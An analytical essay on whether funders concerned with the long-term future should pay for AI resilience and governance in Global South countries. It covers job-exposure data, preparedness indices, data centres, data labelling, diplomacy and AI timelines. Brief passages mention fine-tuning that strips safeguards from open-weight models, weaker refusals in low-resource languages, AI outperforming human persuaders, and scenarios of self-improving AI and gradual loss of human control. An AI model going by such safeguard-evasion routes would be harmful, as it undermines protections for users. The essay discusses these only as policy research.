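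War and poverty make all of this harder. If hackers take down the grid in a region with few electrical engineers, power may stay out for a long time. The writer also imagined a new democratic government facing insurgents who use a foreign AI model to spread disinformation in hundreds of local languages. The government has no contacts at the technology companies and cannot get the material removed, so it resorts to force and starts to resemble the regime it replaced.

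More hopefully, poor countries might need only a few simple measures, like the security checks that airports around the world copied after 9/11. They might also copy or buy defences that rich countries had developed. The writer thought copying would work for software and written procedures but not for complex infrastructure. They disliked the idea of poor countries paying foreign firms for protection against risks that foreign firms had created, but conceded that buying protection could reduce the danger.

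The writer's main conclusion was that better defences in rich countries do not make it acceptable for companies to release AI models incautiously, because the same models will also reach places without those defences. This seems right, and it applies most strongly to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and nobody can recall.

But this conclusion complicates Mubarak's argument. If most poor countries cannot build the necessary institutions by 2030, the best way to protect them in the meantime may be to persuade developers to hold back dangerous models. The people who could persuade them are mostly in the hubs, so even a funder who cared only about Malawi might make a grant in San Francisco.

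The writer called these beliefs tentative and asked for evidence either way. They thought technical literacy in some regions might be low enough to make misuse very unlikely, even if those regions would cope badly with an attack. The 2030 deadline is also only as reliable as the forecast behind it. Institutions that mature in 2040 would still be useful if AI changes the world slowly.

### Exposure and readiness

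Most of the available data is about jobs, and by that measure rich countries are more exposed to AI. Researchers usually estimate exposure by judging which of the tasks in a job AI could do. Office work scores high and farm work scores low, so countries with more office work get higher totals.

The estimates that economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank cite most often are these:

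| What the figure measures | Richer economies | Emerging or middle-income | Low-income | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs that AI may affect, for better or worse | about 60% | 40% | 26% | Georgieva, IMF |
| Jobs that AI could endanger | 33% | 24% | 18% | Melina, IMF |
| Jobs that generative AI could automate | 14.2% | 4.5%, including low-income | see left | World Bank |
| Jobs that AI could make more productive | 18.7% | 16.2%, including low-income | see left | World Bank |
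| Average score on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, from 0 to 1 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.32 | Vota |

The first row comes from *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let's Make Sure It Benefits Humanity* (2024) by Georgieva, who runs the IMF, and matches the figure Mubarak used. She thought roughly half of the affected jobs in advanced economies might benefit. The second row comes from Melina's *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge* (2024). The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) gives lower job figures, partly because it covers only generative AI and uses a different method.

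Mubarak's claim about exposure is false if it refers to job losses, but more plausible if it refers to harm that a country cannot handle. Office jobs may be a small part of employment in poor countries, but the World Bank notes that they make up a growing share of middle-class jobs. India and the Philippines built large industries on call centres and back-office work for foreign companies. One big online freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell 39 percent in 2025, although other studies find no effect or an increase. A German who loses a job to AI can usually claim unemployment insurance, but most workers in developing countries have nothing comparable.

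The preparedness scores come from *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready* (Vota, 2026). The index covers 174 economies and measures their digital infrastructure, their workers' skills and labour policies, their innovation and economic integration, and their regulation. It mostly shows how well a country could adopt AI, not how well it could withstand an attack. Good digital infrastructure, for example, raises a country's score, but a country that runs everything online also gives hackers more to attack.

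*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure closer to what this debate needs. The measure would score a country on the conditions that make it vulnerable, its ability to cope immediately after a shock, and its longer-term policies for reducing the risk. Heavy reliance on digital services counts as a vulnerability. For a chemical or biological attack, it would cover stockpiles of medicine and the training of emergency crews, among other things.

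Applying the framework to Australia revealed some gaps that were useful to find, such as weak stockpiling for health emergencies. Chad would be much harder to assess. Even for Australia, much of the data was out of date, no cybersecurity index published enough detail to use, and there was no standard for how much resilience was enough.

Cruder indicators do support the view that poorer countries are less ready. More than 80 countries had published national AI strategies by mid-2026, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so, according to the World Bank. (Ethiopia has one too, but the World Bank had not assigned it an income group.) In 2025 Europe had about four times as many active fact-checking organisations per person as Africa (139 for 750 million people, compared with 66 for 1.5 billion). Neither comparison proves much alone. Publishing a strategy doesn't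 show that a country can carry it out, and South Africa, which has far more capacity than Rwanda, withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026.

### Three reasons to pay for it

People who want to fund this work often give several reasons at once, and the reasons support different grants.

One argument for building resilience in the Global South is that it would help people alive today. The World Bank reports, from a single study, that students in Ghana gained nearly a year's worth of learning by using Rori, an AI tutor that teaches mathematics by text message, for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months. It cost about $5 per student. Results like that make a strong case to a donor who cares about education, but they are a reason to use longtermist money only if such tutoring is also one of the better ways to influence the very long-term future.

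Another reason is fairness. AI will affect billions of people who had no say in how companies built it or governments regulated it. At the launch of a report on inequality between countries, Kanni Wignaraja of the United Nations Development Programme described a gap between those shaping AI and those being shaped by it (UNDP, *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence*, 2025). Someone can think that Bangladesh deserves a vote on global AI rules even if its vote wouldn't change the outcome. That is a respectable moral view, and it supports paying for negotiators and their travel, but it doesn't depend on the far future.

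The remaining reason is that weak institutions now could make the world permanently worse. This is the only strictly longtermist reason, and the evidence for it is mixed.

The history of technology suggests that gaps between countries eventually close. The World Bank estimates that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40, and computers and the internet 20. ChatGPT spread much faster, and middle-income countries accounted for half of its traffic within six months. UNDP warns that AI could reverse decades of progress in closing the gap between rich and poor countries, but that progress is also evidence that such gaps are not permanent.

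Even in the World Bank's most optimistic scenario for AI, developing economies grow faster than advanced ones. AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing ones, a gain three times as large for the advanced economies. Incomes per person would converge more slowly than these rates suggest, because the rates are for whole economies and populations are growing faster in poor countries.

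AI could still differ from steam engines in important ways. Many countries have become richer by exporting goods made with cheap labour, and smart robots could make that labour worth much less. If that happened everywhere, countries that were still poor might have no obvious way to catch up. Bernardi and colleagues also worry that a sudden loss of jobs could cause political instability that is much harder to fix than the job losses themselves.

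Surveillance is probably the most direct route to lock-in, a situation that is very hard to reverse. The World Bank reports that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import AI surveillance technology after domestic unrest. A government that can identify every protester may be very hard to remove. Mubarak's population figures are relevant here because if many African and South Asian governments became impossible to remove, a large share of humanity would live under them. Still, a dictatorship in one country leaves other countries free, and surveillance states have collapsed before, so this alone would not be an existential catastrophe.

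Funding institutional readiness can also be risky, because the trained officials and good data systems that help a decent government govern well can help a bad one watch its citizens. Podar (2025), in *Why Engaging with Global Majority AI Policy Matters*, calls national safeguards a final line of defence, especially against misuse by states, and names state-led surveillance among the local risks. Where the state is the threat, a grant to its digital ministry could make things worse. Courts, journalists and election monitors would be safer recipients there, though Mubarak's proposals concentrate on officials and regional bodies.

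Weak institutions could affect the long-run future in two further ways. Harm that starts in a poorly defended country might spread to others, and governments outside the hubs might influence how frontier AI develops. Both effects would strengthen Mubarak's case if they are real, and neither depends on poor countries staying poor.

### Critics who reject the longtermist starting point

Some people think it is a mistake even to ask which grant does most for the far future. The reader who worried about regions burdened by poverty also thought that longtermism was too confined to its own intellectual circle. This reader argued that because the future starts from the present, longtermists should work on both at once and test their ideas in real communities before applying them to the far future.

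Mubarak mostly agreed, replying that nobody can safeguard the year 2500 without feeding and educating people in 2025, but added that building only for 2025 would leave brittle systems, unprepared for the changes ahead. This answer is enough for a grant that helps both generations, but it doesn't help much when their needs conflict. For example, Mubarak gives a funder with $1 million no way to choose between school meals in Nigeria and a fellowship for people who will write AI rules in ten years.

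AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the social effects of automated decisions, offers a sharper criticism. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that future people matter but reject the methods longtermists use to set priorities. They object that many advocates treat superintelligent AI as inevitable, when societies could still choose whether to build it. They also object to false precision. If preventing extinction would save an almost unlimited number of future people, even a 1 percent chance of doing so outweighs any harm to people alive now. But that 1 percent is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, so it is much less reliable than odds measured over many coin flips.

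Their last objection is that the arithmetic isn't neutral, although it looks that way because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. Lives are much easier to count than dignity or rights, so calculations based on preventing extinction tend to leave dignity and rights out.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who multiplies a guess by a trillion and treats the answer as a finding, but it is less clear what should replace the guess. A donor who doesn't estimate the chance of catastrophe still must decide how much to spend on preventing it, and spending nothing implies great confidence that the chance is very low. Müller and Spielkamp also claim that longtermists conveniently worry about risks that don't threaten AI companies' business models. That claim seemed more convincing before OpenAI paused training and shelved a model over safety problems.

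They are hostile to longtermism, but their argument helps Mubarak. They argue that longtermists may neglect dangers with complicated causes. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracies, which could then fail to cooperate, and this could leave the world unable to deal with an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as a misaligned AI, but admit that empirical research is needed to establish whether longtermists undervalue it. If they are right that the route is plausible, longtermists have reason to care about courts and elections in countries that will never train a frontier model.

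## The case that Global South governments can influence frontier AI

Someone who thinks the frontier matters most might still send money to Delhi or Nairobi if they believe governments there can influence frontier AI. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) made a detailed case for this view in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* They asked only whether countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could affect the chance of a global catastrophe from misaligned AI, leaving aside fairness and the harm AI might do locally. They thought most people working on that risk assumed the answer was no. As an example, they noted that when Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was hiring for AI policy in 2023, it preferred candidates who knew the US, the EU, the UK or China.

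A December 2023 paper gave four reasons to think that Global South governments can influence frontier AI. Companies might train frontier models in data centres in these countries. Workers there rate models' answers during training. Programmers there could turn open-weight models into more dangerous ones. And governments there have changed international rules before by acting together. But companies build AI rather differently now than they did when the paper came out.

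### Hosting the data centres

Abungu and colleagues used India as their main example. Its government had built 18 supercomputers by 2023, and the best of them, AIRAWAT, ranked 75th in the world. Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres there over the next decade. Distance is less of an obstacle to training a model than to running a chatbot, because training doesn't require a constant exchange of data with users. Abungu and colleagues wanted host governments to inspect data centres at random and make companies report large training runs. On its own supercomputers, a government could also insist on a pause if a model showed dangerous capabilities and signs of misalignment.

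One estimate put the smallest site that could train a leading model at 10 megawatts. That threshold was low enough to include Amazon's data centre in South Africa, which has a 10-megawatt solar farm. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the largest working AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts. Few countries can compete at that scale, but India might. In October 2025 Google said it would spend $15 billion on a gigawatt-scale hub in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. The United Arab Emirates, which is rich and only loosely part of the Global South, is planning a five-gigawatt campus with American companies.

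The best chips for these buildings come from American firms, so the US government can limit how many arrive. Abungu and colleagues predicted that India was unlikely to lose access to them, and they were narrowly right. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports to India and most other countries. The Trump administration dropped it in May, just before it was due to take effect.

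Hosting a data centre also gives a government less control than it seems to. Governments that host mines bargain hardest once a company has invested in a mine it can't move. A company can't move a data centre either, but it can train its models elsewhere. If it had sites in several countries, it could train its next model in Iowa, where OpenAI trained GPT-4, and use a site in India to answer Indian customers' questions.

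Abungu and colleagues conceded much of this. They thought American regulation was probably the main way to restrain American companies, and that host countries would help mostly by cooperating with it. Their cooperation could still matter, because if the US and China ever agreed to limit training, somebody would have to check the data centres in Visakhapatnam and Abu Dhabi, and inspectors would need the host countries' permission.

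### Rating the answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a company trains a base model, uses it to generate several answers to each question, and pays people to pick the better ones. It then trains a second model to predict those choices and uses the predictions as a reward while training the first model further. The method makes models more helpful and teaches them to refuse harmful requests.

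Some of the people who label data for frontier AI companies are in poor countries. Sama, a San Francisco firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, labelled data for OpenAI and reportedly paid Kenyan labellers about $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggested that governments raise the minimum wage for this work, require psychological support and tax the industry more heavily. Training would then cost more, so fewer companies could afford to build dangerous systems. They expected the objection that no poor country would tax its own jobs away, and replied that rich countries could offer aid and loans in return for the higher taxes.

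Data labelling costs too little for governments to gain influence over AI companies by raising labellers' pay. A thousand labellers at $16 a day cost about $4 million a year. Doubling their pay would add another $4 million, while American AI firms raised $194 billion in venture capital in 2025. Abungu and colleagues admitted that the leading companies might pay the higher wages. The companies could also hire elsewhere. Sama ended its work for OpenAI in 2022, months ahead of schedule, and OpenAI still released ChatGPT that November.

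Training also depends less on low-wage data labelling than it did. Software can check whether a mathematical answer is right or a program runs, and the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how much a model could improve when rewarded for passing such checks. Companies still pay people for feedback, but many of these people are now doctors, lawyers and engineers whom firms such as Mercor hire to write and grade difficult tasks. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much they still spend on low-wage labelling.

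Even if the tax did change what companies do, it might make models less safe, because it would raise the price of a method that companies use partly for safety, and they might use it less. Kenyan labellers deserve better pay and psychological support for their own sake, but their government can't influence frontier AI much by providing these.

### Modifying open-weight models

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on new examples. It costs far less than building one from scratch, and it can remove safeguards as well as add skills. In early 2023, researchers fine-tuned one of Meta's models on 70,000 of users' conversations with ChatGPT. The resulting model, Vicuna, scored 92 percent of ChatGPT's quality with GPT-4 as the judge. Stricter tests showed that such models had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident, orderly style and little of its knowledge. Orca, a later model, did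 better because it was trained on a stronger model's explanations as well as its answers.

Abungu and colleagues argued that India and Singapore had the people to do this with frontier models. Singapore ranked third in a 2023 index of national AI capacity, and India ranked second for talent. According to the 2022 edition of Stanford's AI index, Indian developers contributed 24.2 percent of the AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That was more than developers in the US, or in the EU and UK combined.

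Open-weight models have improved a great deal since Vicuna. Xiaomi says its newest open-weight model scores 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*). Claude Opus 5.5, the leading model of any kind in September 2026, scores 58. Open-weight models are therefore still behind, but a modified version of one could do far more than Vicuna.

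Abungu and colleagues expected Meta to keep supplying the strongest open-weight models, but the three strongest in September 2026 came from Xiaomi, Z.ai and Moonshot, all in Beijing. A funder who worries about modified models could try to persuade those companies to withhold their most dangerous models.

The Indian government could require developers to assess the risks before they fine-tune the most capable models, and to get approval before releasing a high-risk one. Abungu and colleagues proposed both rules, but acknowledged that they require a competent regulator, which most countries in the Global South lack. They thought India and Singapore could enforce them because both enforce their tax laws well. But anyone willing to break Indian law can also rent computers abroad, so the government may not be able to stop them. India has enough of the world's programmers that its rules would still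 be worth having, but a similar law in Malawi would reach almost nobody.

### Two earlier victories

The remaining argument is about diplomacy and depends much less on how companies build AI. Abungu and colleagues drew mainly on two negotiations in which developing countries changed international rules by agreeing on why the existing ones were unfair.

In climate negotiations, many developing countries argued that cutting emissions quickly would slow their growth, and India made that case at the Paris conference in 2015. It was the world's third-largest emitter and relied on coal to bring electricity to its poor. Its prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that rich countries should cut most because they had caused most of the problem and had the most room to cut. Under the resulting agreement, developed countries should lead with absolute reductions across their whole economies, while developing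 countries are only encouraged to move towards such targets.

The other was about drug patents. A 1994 trade agreement known as TRIPS required members of the World Trade Organization to grant patents of at least 20 years, including on medicines. AIDS was killing large numbers of people in South Africa at the time, and the patented drugs were too expensive for most patients. In 2001 a group of African governments, joined by Brazil, India and others, asked for a special WTO meeting on access to medicines. That November all the WTO's members declared at Doha that a government could license other firms to make a patented drug without the owner's consent, and could choose its own grounds for doing so. A 2003 decision let countries with no drug factories import the copies.

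Developing countries' victories on climate and drug patents were both smaller than they look. These countries had to do more under the Paris Agreement than under the earlier Kyoto Protocol, which had set them no targets. The drug import procedure was so cumbersome that only Rwanda is known to have used it in its first two decades, to buy AIDS drugs from Canada. The patent fight also took nine years, from the treaty to the import rule.

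The bigger difficulty is that the countries had something to bargain with. The WTO works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and a climate deal without India would have been close to pointless. By contrast, OpenAI doesn't need Kenya's consent to train a model. The countries also wanted more freedom for themselves, whereas a safety treaty would have to restrain others. The closest case that Abungu and colleagues mention is South Africa, which gave up its nuclear weapons and became an influential voice for disarmament, but the nuclear powers kept their weapons.

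Abungu and colleagues also saw that this influence could make things worse. If many governments decided that highly capable AI was essential to their development, they might vote for weaker safety rules, relax their privacy and labour laws, and invite companies to train models in their countries. In a 2018 report, the consultancy Access Partnership and the University of Pretoria had already urged African countries to focus on adopting AI. They cited a forecast that AI could double growth in countries like the US and China, and argued that even a fraction of that would transform African economies.

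That story is attractive and may be partly true, so it could spread easily. To counter it, Abungu and colleagues recommended including these countries in negotiations from the start and holding conferences where officials could learn about the risks. Even longtermists who doubt that the Indian or South African government could make AI safer might worry that it could make AI more dangerous, which gives them a reason to pay for briefings in Delhi or Pretoria.

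### What India's summit produced

The first global AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, was about frontier AI and existential risk. India hosted the fourth, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, with the theme "People, Planet, and Progress". Its closing declaration endorsed AI that is "collaborative, trusted, resilient and efficient", and 92 countries and international organisations signed it, according to Sengupta (2026) in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*. Only 28 countries and the EU had signed the Bletchley declaration.

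Rich countries had started to move away from safety before the Delhi summit. The Paris summit of February 2025 already had a much broader agenda, and in the same month Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The shift at Delhi therefore may not have come only from more countries joining and putting development first.

Leading AI companies also made some narrower promises in Delhi, agreeing to share data on how people use their models and to develop tests of how well the models work in many languages. On 20 February, research groups from India, Africa and Brazil launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which plans to build some of those tests. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists the network's other projects for the year, on harms to women, government purchasing, the evaluation of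 AI's effects on jobs, and AI tools for health workers.

Most of this is about using AI safely and has little to do with what companies train, but the language tests are an exception. Models' safeguards tend to be weaker in languages that make up little of their training data, and fixes made in English often fail to carry over. Anyone in the world can type a dangerous request in one of those languages. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil tested models with hostile prompts in English and Portuguese and found that whether a model refuses can depend on which minority group the prompt targets. Frontier companies need findings like that and can't easily get them without people who speak the languages.

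Governments might also have influence as buyers, because one that buys a lot of AI can insist on safety tests before it pays. At the launch, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant complained that there was "no penalty of not being safe". Losing a government contract would be such a penalty. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras pointed out that Africa, China and the UN were starting similar networks at the same time, and asked them to coordinate. A funder who gives to several of these networks may pay for the same work more than once.

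### The UN, and who didn't sign

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can compare their rules. In February 2026 the secretary-general proposed 40 experts for the panel, drawn from every region. The two bodies give smaller countries a place to be heard and evidence that doesn't come from an AI company, though neither body can order a company to stop training.

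In September, the leaders or ministers of about 20 countries called for stronger oversight of AI. Kenya and South Africa signed, along with Canada, Germany and Australia. The signatories wanted companies to test advanced systems before release and give independent evaluators access (Radio Generation, *Kenya joins 20 nations in demanding stronger AI safeguards*, 2026). They also wanted countries to share reports of incidents (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026), and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (quoted in Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

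This is the best recent evidence for Abungu and colleagues' argument. Two African governments signed a statement about frontier risk, though a development-first policy would have given them reason not to. But the statement is not binding, and neither the US nor China signed it. Donald Trump told the General Assembly at the opening of its debate that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Nick Moes, who runs the AI governance group The Future Society, welcomed the statement but said governments would have to back it with money and diplomatic effort.

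The talks that probably matter most for frontier AI are between the US and China alone. Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI after Trump met Xi Jinping. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, had aptly said at the Delhi launch that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies".

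Both countries are looking for partners, though. China has offered developing countries help with AI since at least 2024, when the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). The rival American group, Pax Silica, had grown to 24 members by June. Its focus is economic, and the US official promoting it said there was "no ceiling to technology" (IANS, *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations*, 2026).

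A country that both sides want could ask for something in return, such as a place at the talks or access to safety tests. It is at least as likely to ask for chips and investment. If so, competition between the two sides will strengthen the development-first story, and officials who understand the risks will be more useful inside these governments.

### Kenya's many seats

Kenya has accepted nearly every seat it has been offered on international AI bodies. It belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, where the only other members outside the traditional West are Singapore, Japan and South Korea. In December 2025 the network changed its name to the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is more accurate because its members develop and compare methods of testing models. India announced a safety institute in January 2025, but Sengupta's list of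 the network's members doesn't include India.

Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that talks on AI safety gained momentum after Kenya's president, William Ruto, discussed the subject with France's Emmanuel Macron at a summit in Nairobi. In September Kenya also signed a declaration with Anthropic covering training, research, public services, and AI safety and evaluation, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had named Kenya in a report on threats, according to Whitehead's *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (2026).

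The declaration gives Kenyan officials contacts at a frontier company, which very few poor countries have. It also protects Kenya's control over its own data. But it commits nobody to a particular project, and nothing in its published terms gives Kenya a say in what Anthropic trains.

Kenya is less prepared to use these seats than the list suggests. Its AI policy was still a draft in 2026, and officials had yet to open it to public comment, according to The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy*. Sengupta notes that the network's members differ widely in capacity, and that their shared tests may not suit other languages and societies. Kenya's seat is mostly symbolic without good evaluators, but a delegation with two of them could probably help adapt the tests.

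### Latin America's borrowed laws

The Latin American survey, written by a Brazilian sympathetic to the idea that the region could matter, still describes its countries as consumers with little leverage over computing power, access to models or the rules for deploying them.

Brazil, Chile, Peru, Mexico and Colombia all modelled their AI laws and bills on the EU's AI Act, sometimes word for word. They kept its protections for people who encounter AI systems but left out its rules for the most capable models. None of the texts sets a threshold for computing power or mentions loss of control. Peru's were the first binding, general AI rules in Latin America to take effect. No government in the region runs a working AI safety institute, and none belongs to the international network of such institutes.

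Brazil has gone furthest. Its bill, PL 2338, refers to general-purpose models and systemic risk, and would require companies to report serious incidents. The government also said at the Paris summit that it would create a safety institute, though one focused on environmental uses of AI. Two Brazilian think tanks have proposed an advisory body with technical staff, which is closer to what a longtermist would want, but it has no budget or legal mandate.

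The survey expresses hope that Brazil might one day broker an AI agreement between larger powers, as it has done in climate talks. Brazil would first need diplomats who understand what such an agreement has to verify, and a safety institute could train them.

### A few capitals

India has the strongest claim to influence among Global South governments. It is the only low- or middle-income country besides China that combines gigawatt-scale data centres under construction or in planning, a large share of the world's programmers, and a market that every AI company wants. Abungu and colleagues said little about markets, but a company shut out of India couldn't replace several hundred million users there, even if it could easily move its training runs elsewhere. India has barely used this power so far. Its November 2025 AI guidelines rely mostly on existing law, and a group that persuaded the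 government to require safety tests for frontier models could have a large effect.

Singapore is rich and small, and its influence comes from its ability to bring people together. In 2025 it hosted researchers from the US, China and elsewhere to agree on priorities for safety research, which would have been harder to do in Washington or Beijing. Its safety institute also works on testing models in several languages. Kenya has seats in international forums and useful contacts, but not yet the staff. Brazil has a good AI bill, a diplomatic tradition and some involvement in the Shanghai organisation. The UAE may host more computing power than any of them, but it has little need for charitable funding.

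None of these governments can stop a training run in California, but at best they can make a safety agreement easier to reach and check, or keep a bloc of countries from weakening one. That might justify paying for a few specialists in each of four cities, though a funder would need to assess the particular ministry and negotiation. The argument doesn't extend to the Global South as a whole. Zambia and Bangladesh have no data centres on this scale, no seat in the testing network and little to bargain with, so the case for a longtermist grant in Lusaka or Dhaka has to rest on what it does for resilience.

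## How far the answer depends on the speed of change

Resilience takes years to build, so funding it in Lusaka or Dhaka does little good if AI transforms the world before the work is finished. Mubarak accepts this, so the essay's argument depends on the claim that many experts expect gradual change.

That claim does not distinguish between when advanced AI arrives, how fast it then improves, and how fast societies adopt it. AI might make little progress until 2045 and then improve very quickly over six months. Or it might match human experts in 2028 and still take thirty years to change how hospitals and tax offices work. A government would have decades to prepare in either case, but in the first it would have little idea what to prepare for.

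### What the experts expect

Most forecasts predict when general AI will arrive, but they define it differently. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. On the prediction site Metaculus, the "first general AI system" has to pass a long Turing test and assemble a model car, among other things. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers conducted in late 2023.

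| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Experts, 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
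| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

The last two rows describe nearly the same thing, but the answers are 69 years apart. The experts' forecast is also later than the 2050 figure suggests, because they gave an 80 percent chance that most of their panel would agree AGI exists before 2100, which implies only about a 40 percent chance by 2050. But the institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

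None of these dates shows whether change will be sudden. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the argument that AI will do nearly all research and, through a feedback loop, make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Roughly half gave the argument at least an even chance of being right. Such a loop could start if an AI built its own successor without human involvement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of that at about 30 percent by 2027 and roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028, The Decoder (2026) reported.

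Many experts expect gradual change, but about as many take a sudden jump seriously. The survey that shows this is three years old, and Clark works for a company with an interest in the answer.

### How change could be sudden

An AI company's progress depends partly on how many good researchers it has. Once its models can do the researchers' work, it can run thousands of copies around the clock. The copies find better ways to train AI, so the next model is a better researcher and finds the next improvement sooner. If each round takes less time than the last, several years of progress could fit into a few months. But research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and the copies still need chips for their experiments. If these obstacles grow faster than the AI's skill, progress will speed up for a while and then settle down.

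The companies report that they are automating research quickly. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, though its own models made the ratings. Independent evidence is weaker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen at a fairly steady 14 points a year since September 2024, so the extra automation has not yet produced an obvious acceleration.

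If the loop does take off, it will do so inside a few companies. It might finish in less than the two years an official in Dhaka would need to complete a governance fellowship.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could also lose control permanently without any sudden jump. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people, and that this reason would disappear if AI made people unnecessary.

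Companies make what people want because people have money, which most people get by doing work that somebody needs. Labour has received about 60 percent of American output for more than a century. If AI does the work instead, workers lose their wages and their influence over what companies make. A firm that insists on human oversight would also tend to lose business to one that doesn't. People might still live comfortably on investments or government payments while having less and less say in the economy. In the worst case, AI companies would outbid them for land and energy, and even basic goods would become unaffordable.

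Culture has a similar safeguard. Harmful ideas need people to spread them, and an ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs out of followers. This safeguard weakens if AI systems write, recommend and even read most of what circulates.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that troops will refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil money can more easily ignore their citizens because they depend less on their taxes. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect everywhere, and automated police wouldn't refuse orders.

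A government might address the economic problem by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that many remedies similarly move the problem elsewhere. They also think the process could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

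The Latin American survey's Brazilian author thought this would sound familiar in the region, because it resembles old worries about dependence on foreign powers. It could be worse in a country with no AI companies. The US could replace income tax with a tax on AI profits, but Malawi might lose its income tax revenue and have no AI profits to tax. Its government could then come to depend on foreign companies or donors.

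*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) supports spending beyond the labs if loss of control is gradual. According to the paper, managing a gradual loss depends in large part on how societies adopt AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs.

However, gradual disempowerment doesn't require slow progress in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. If AI stalled at a level where firms and armies still needed people, much of the danger would go away.

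### Slow adoption

The best-known argument for slow change is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call electricity and the internet normal too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Someone has to invent an AI method, someone else has to turn it into a useful product, and then people have to start using it. Firms and laws often have to change as well. Each step takes time, and a more capable model speeds up only some of them.

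Electricity brought American factories little extra productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once owners redesigned their factories around production lines. There is another kind of delay in medicine. The software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

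In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor noted that this use took up at most 3.5 percent of working hours. More recent figures still show a gap between using AI and gaining from it. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 percent.

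There is stronger evidence against another of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, as they did about an earlier experiment, that people often give to charity willingly, but the result still casts some doubt on their prediction.

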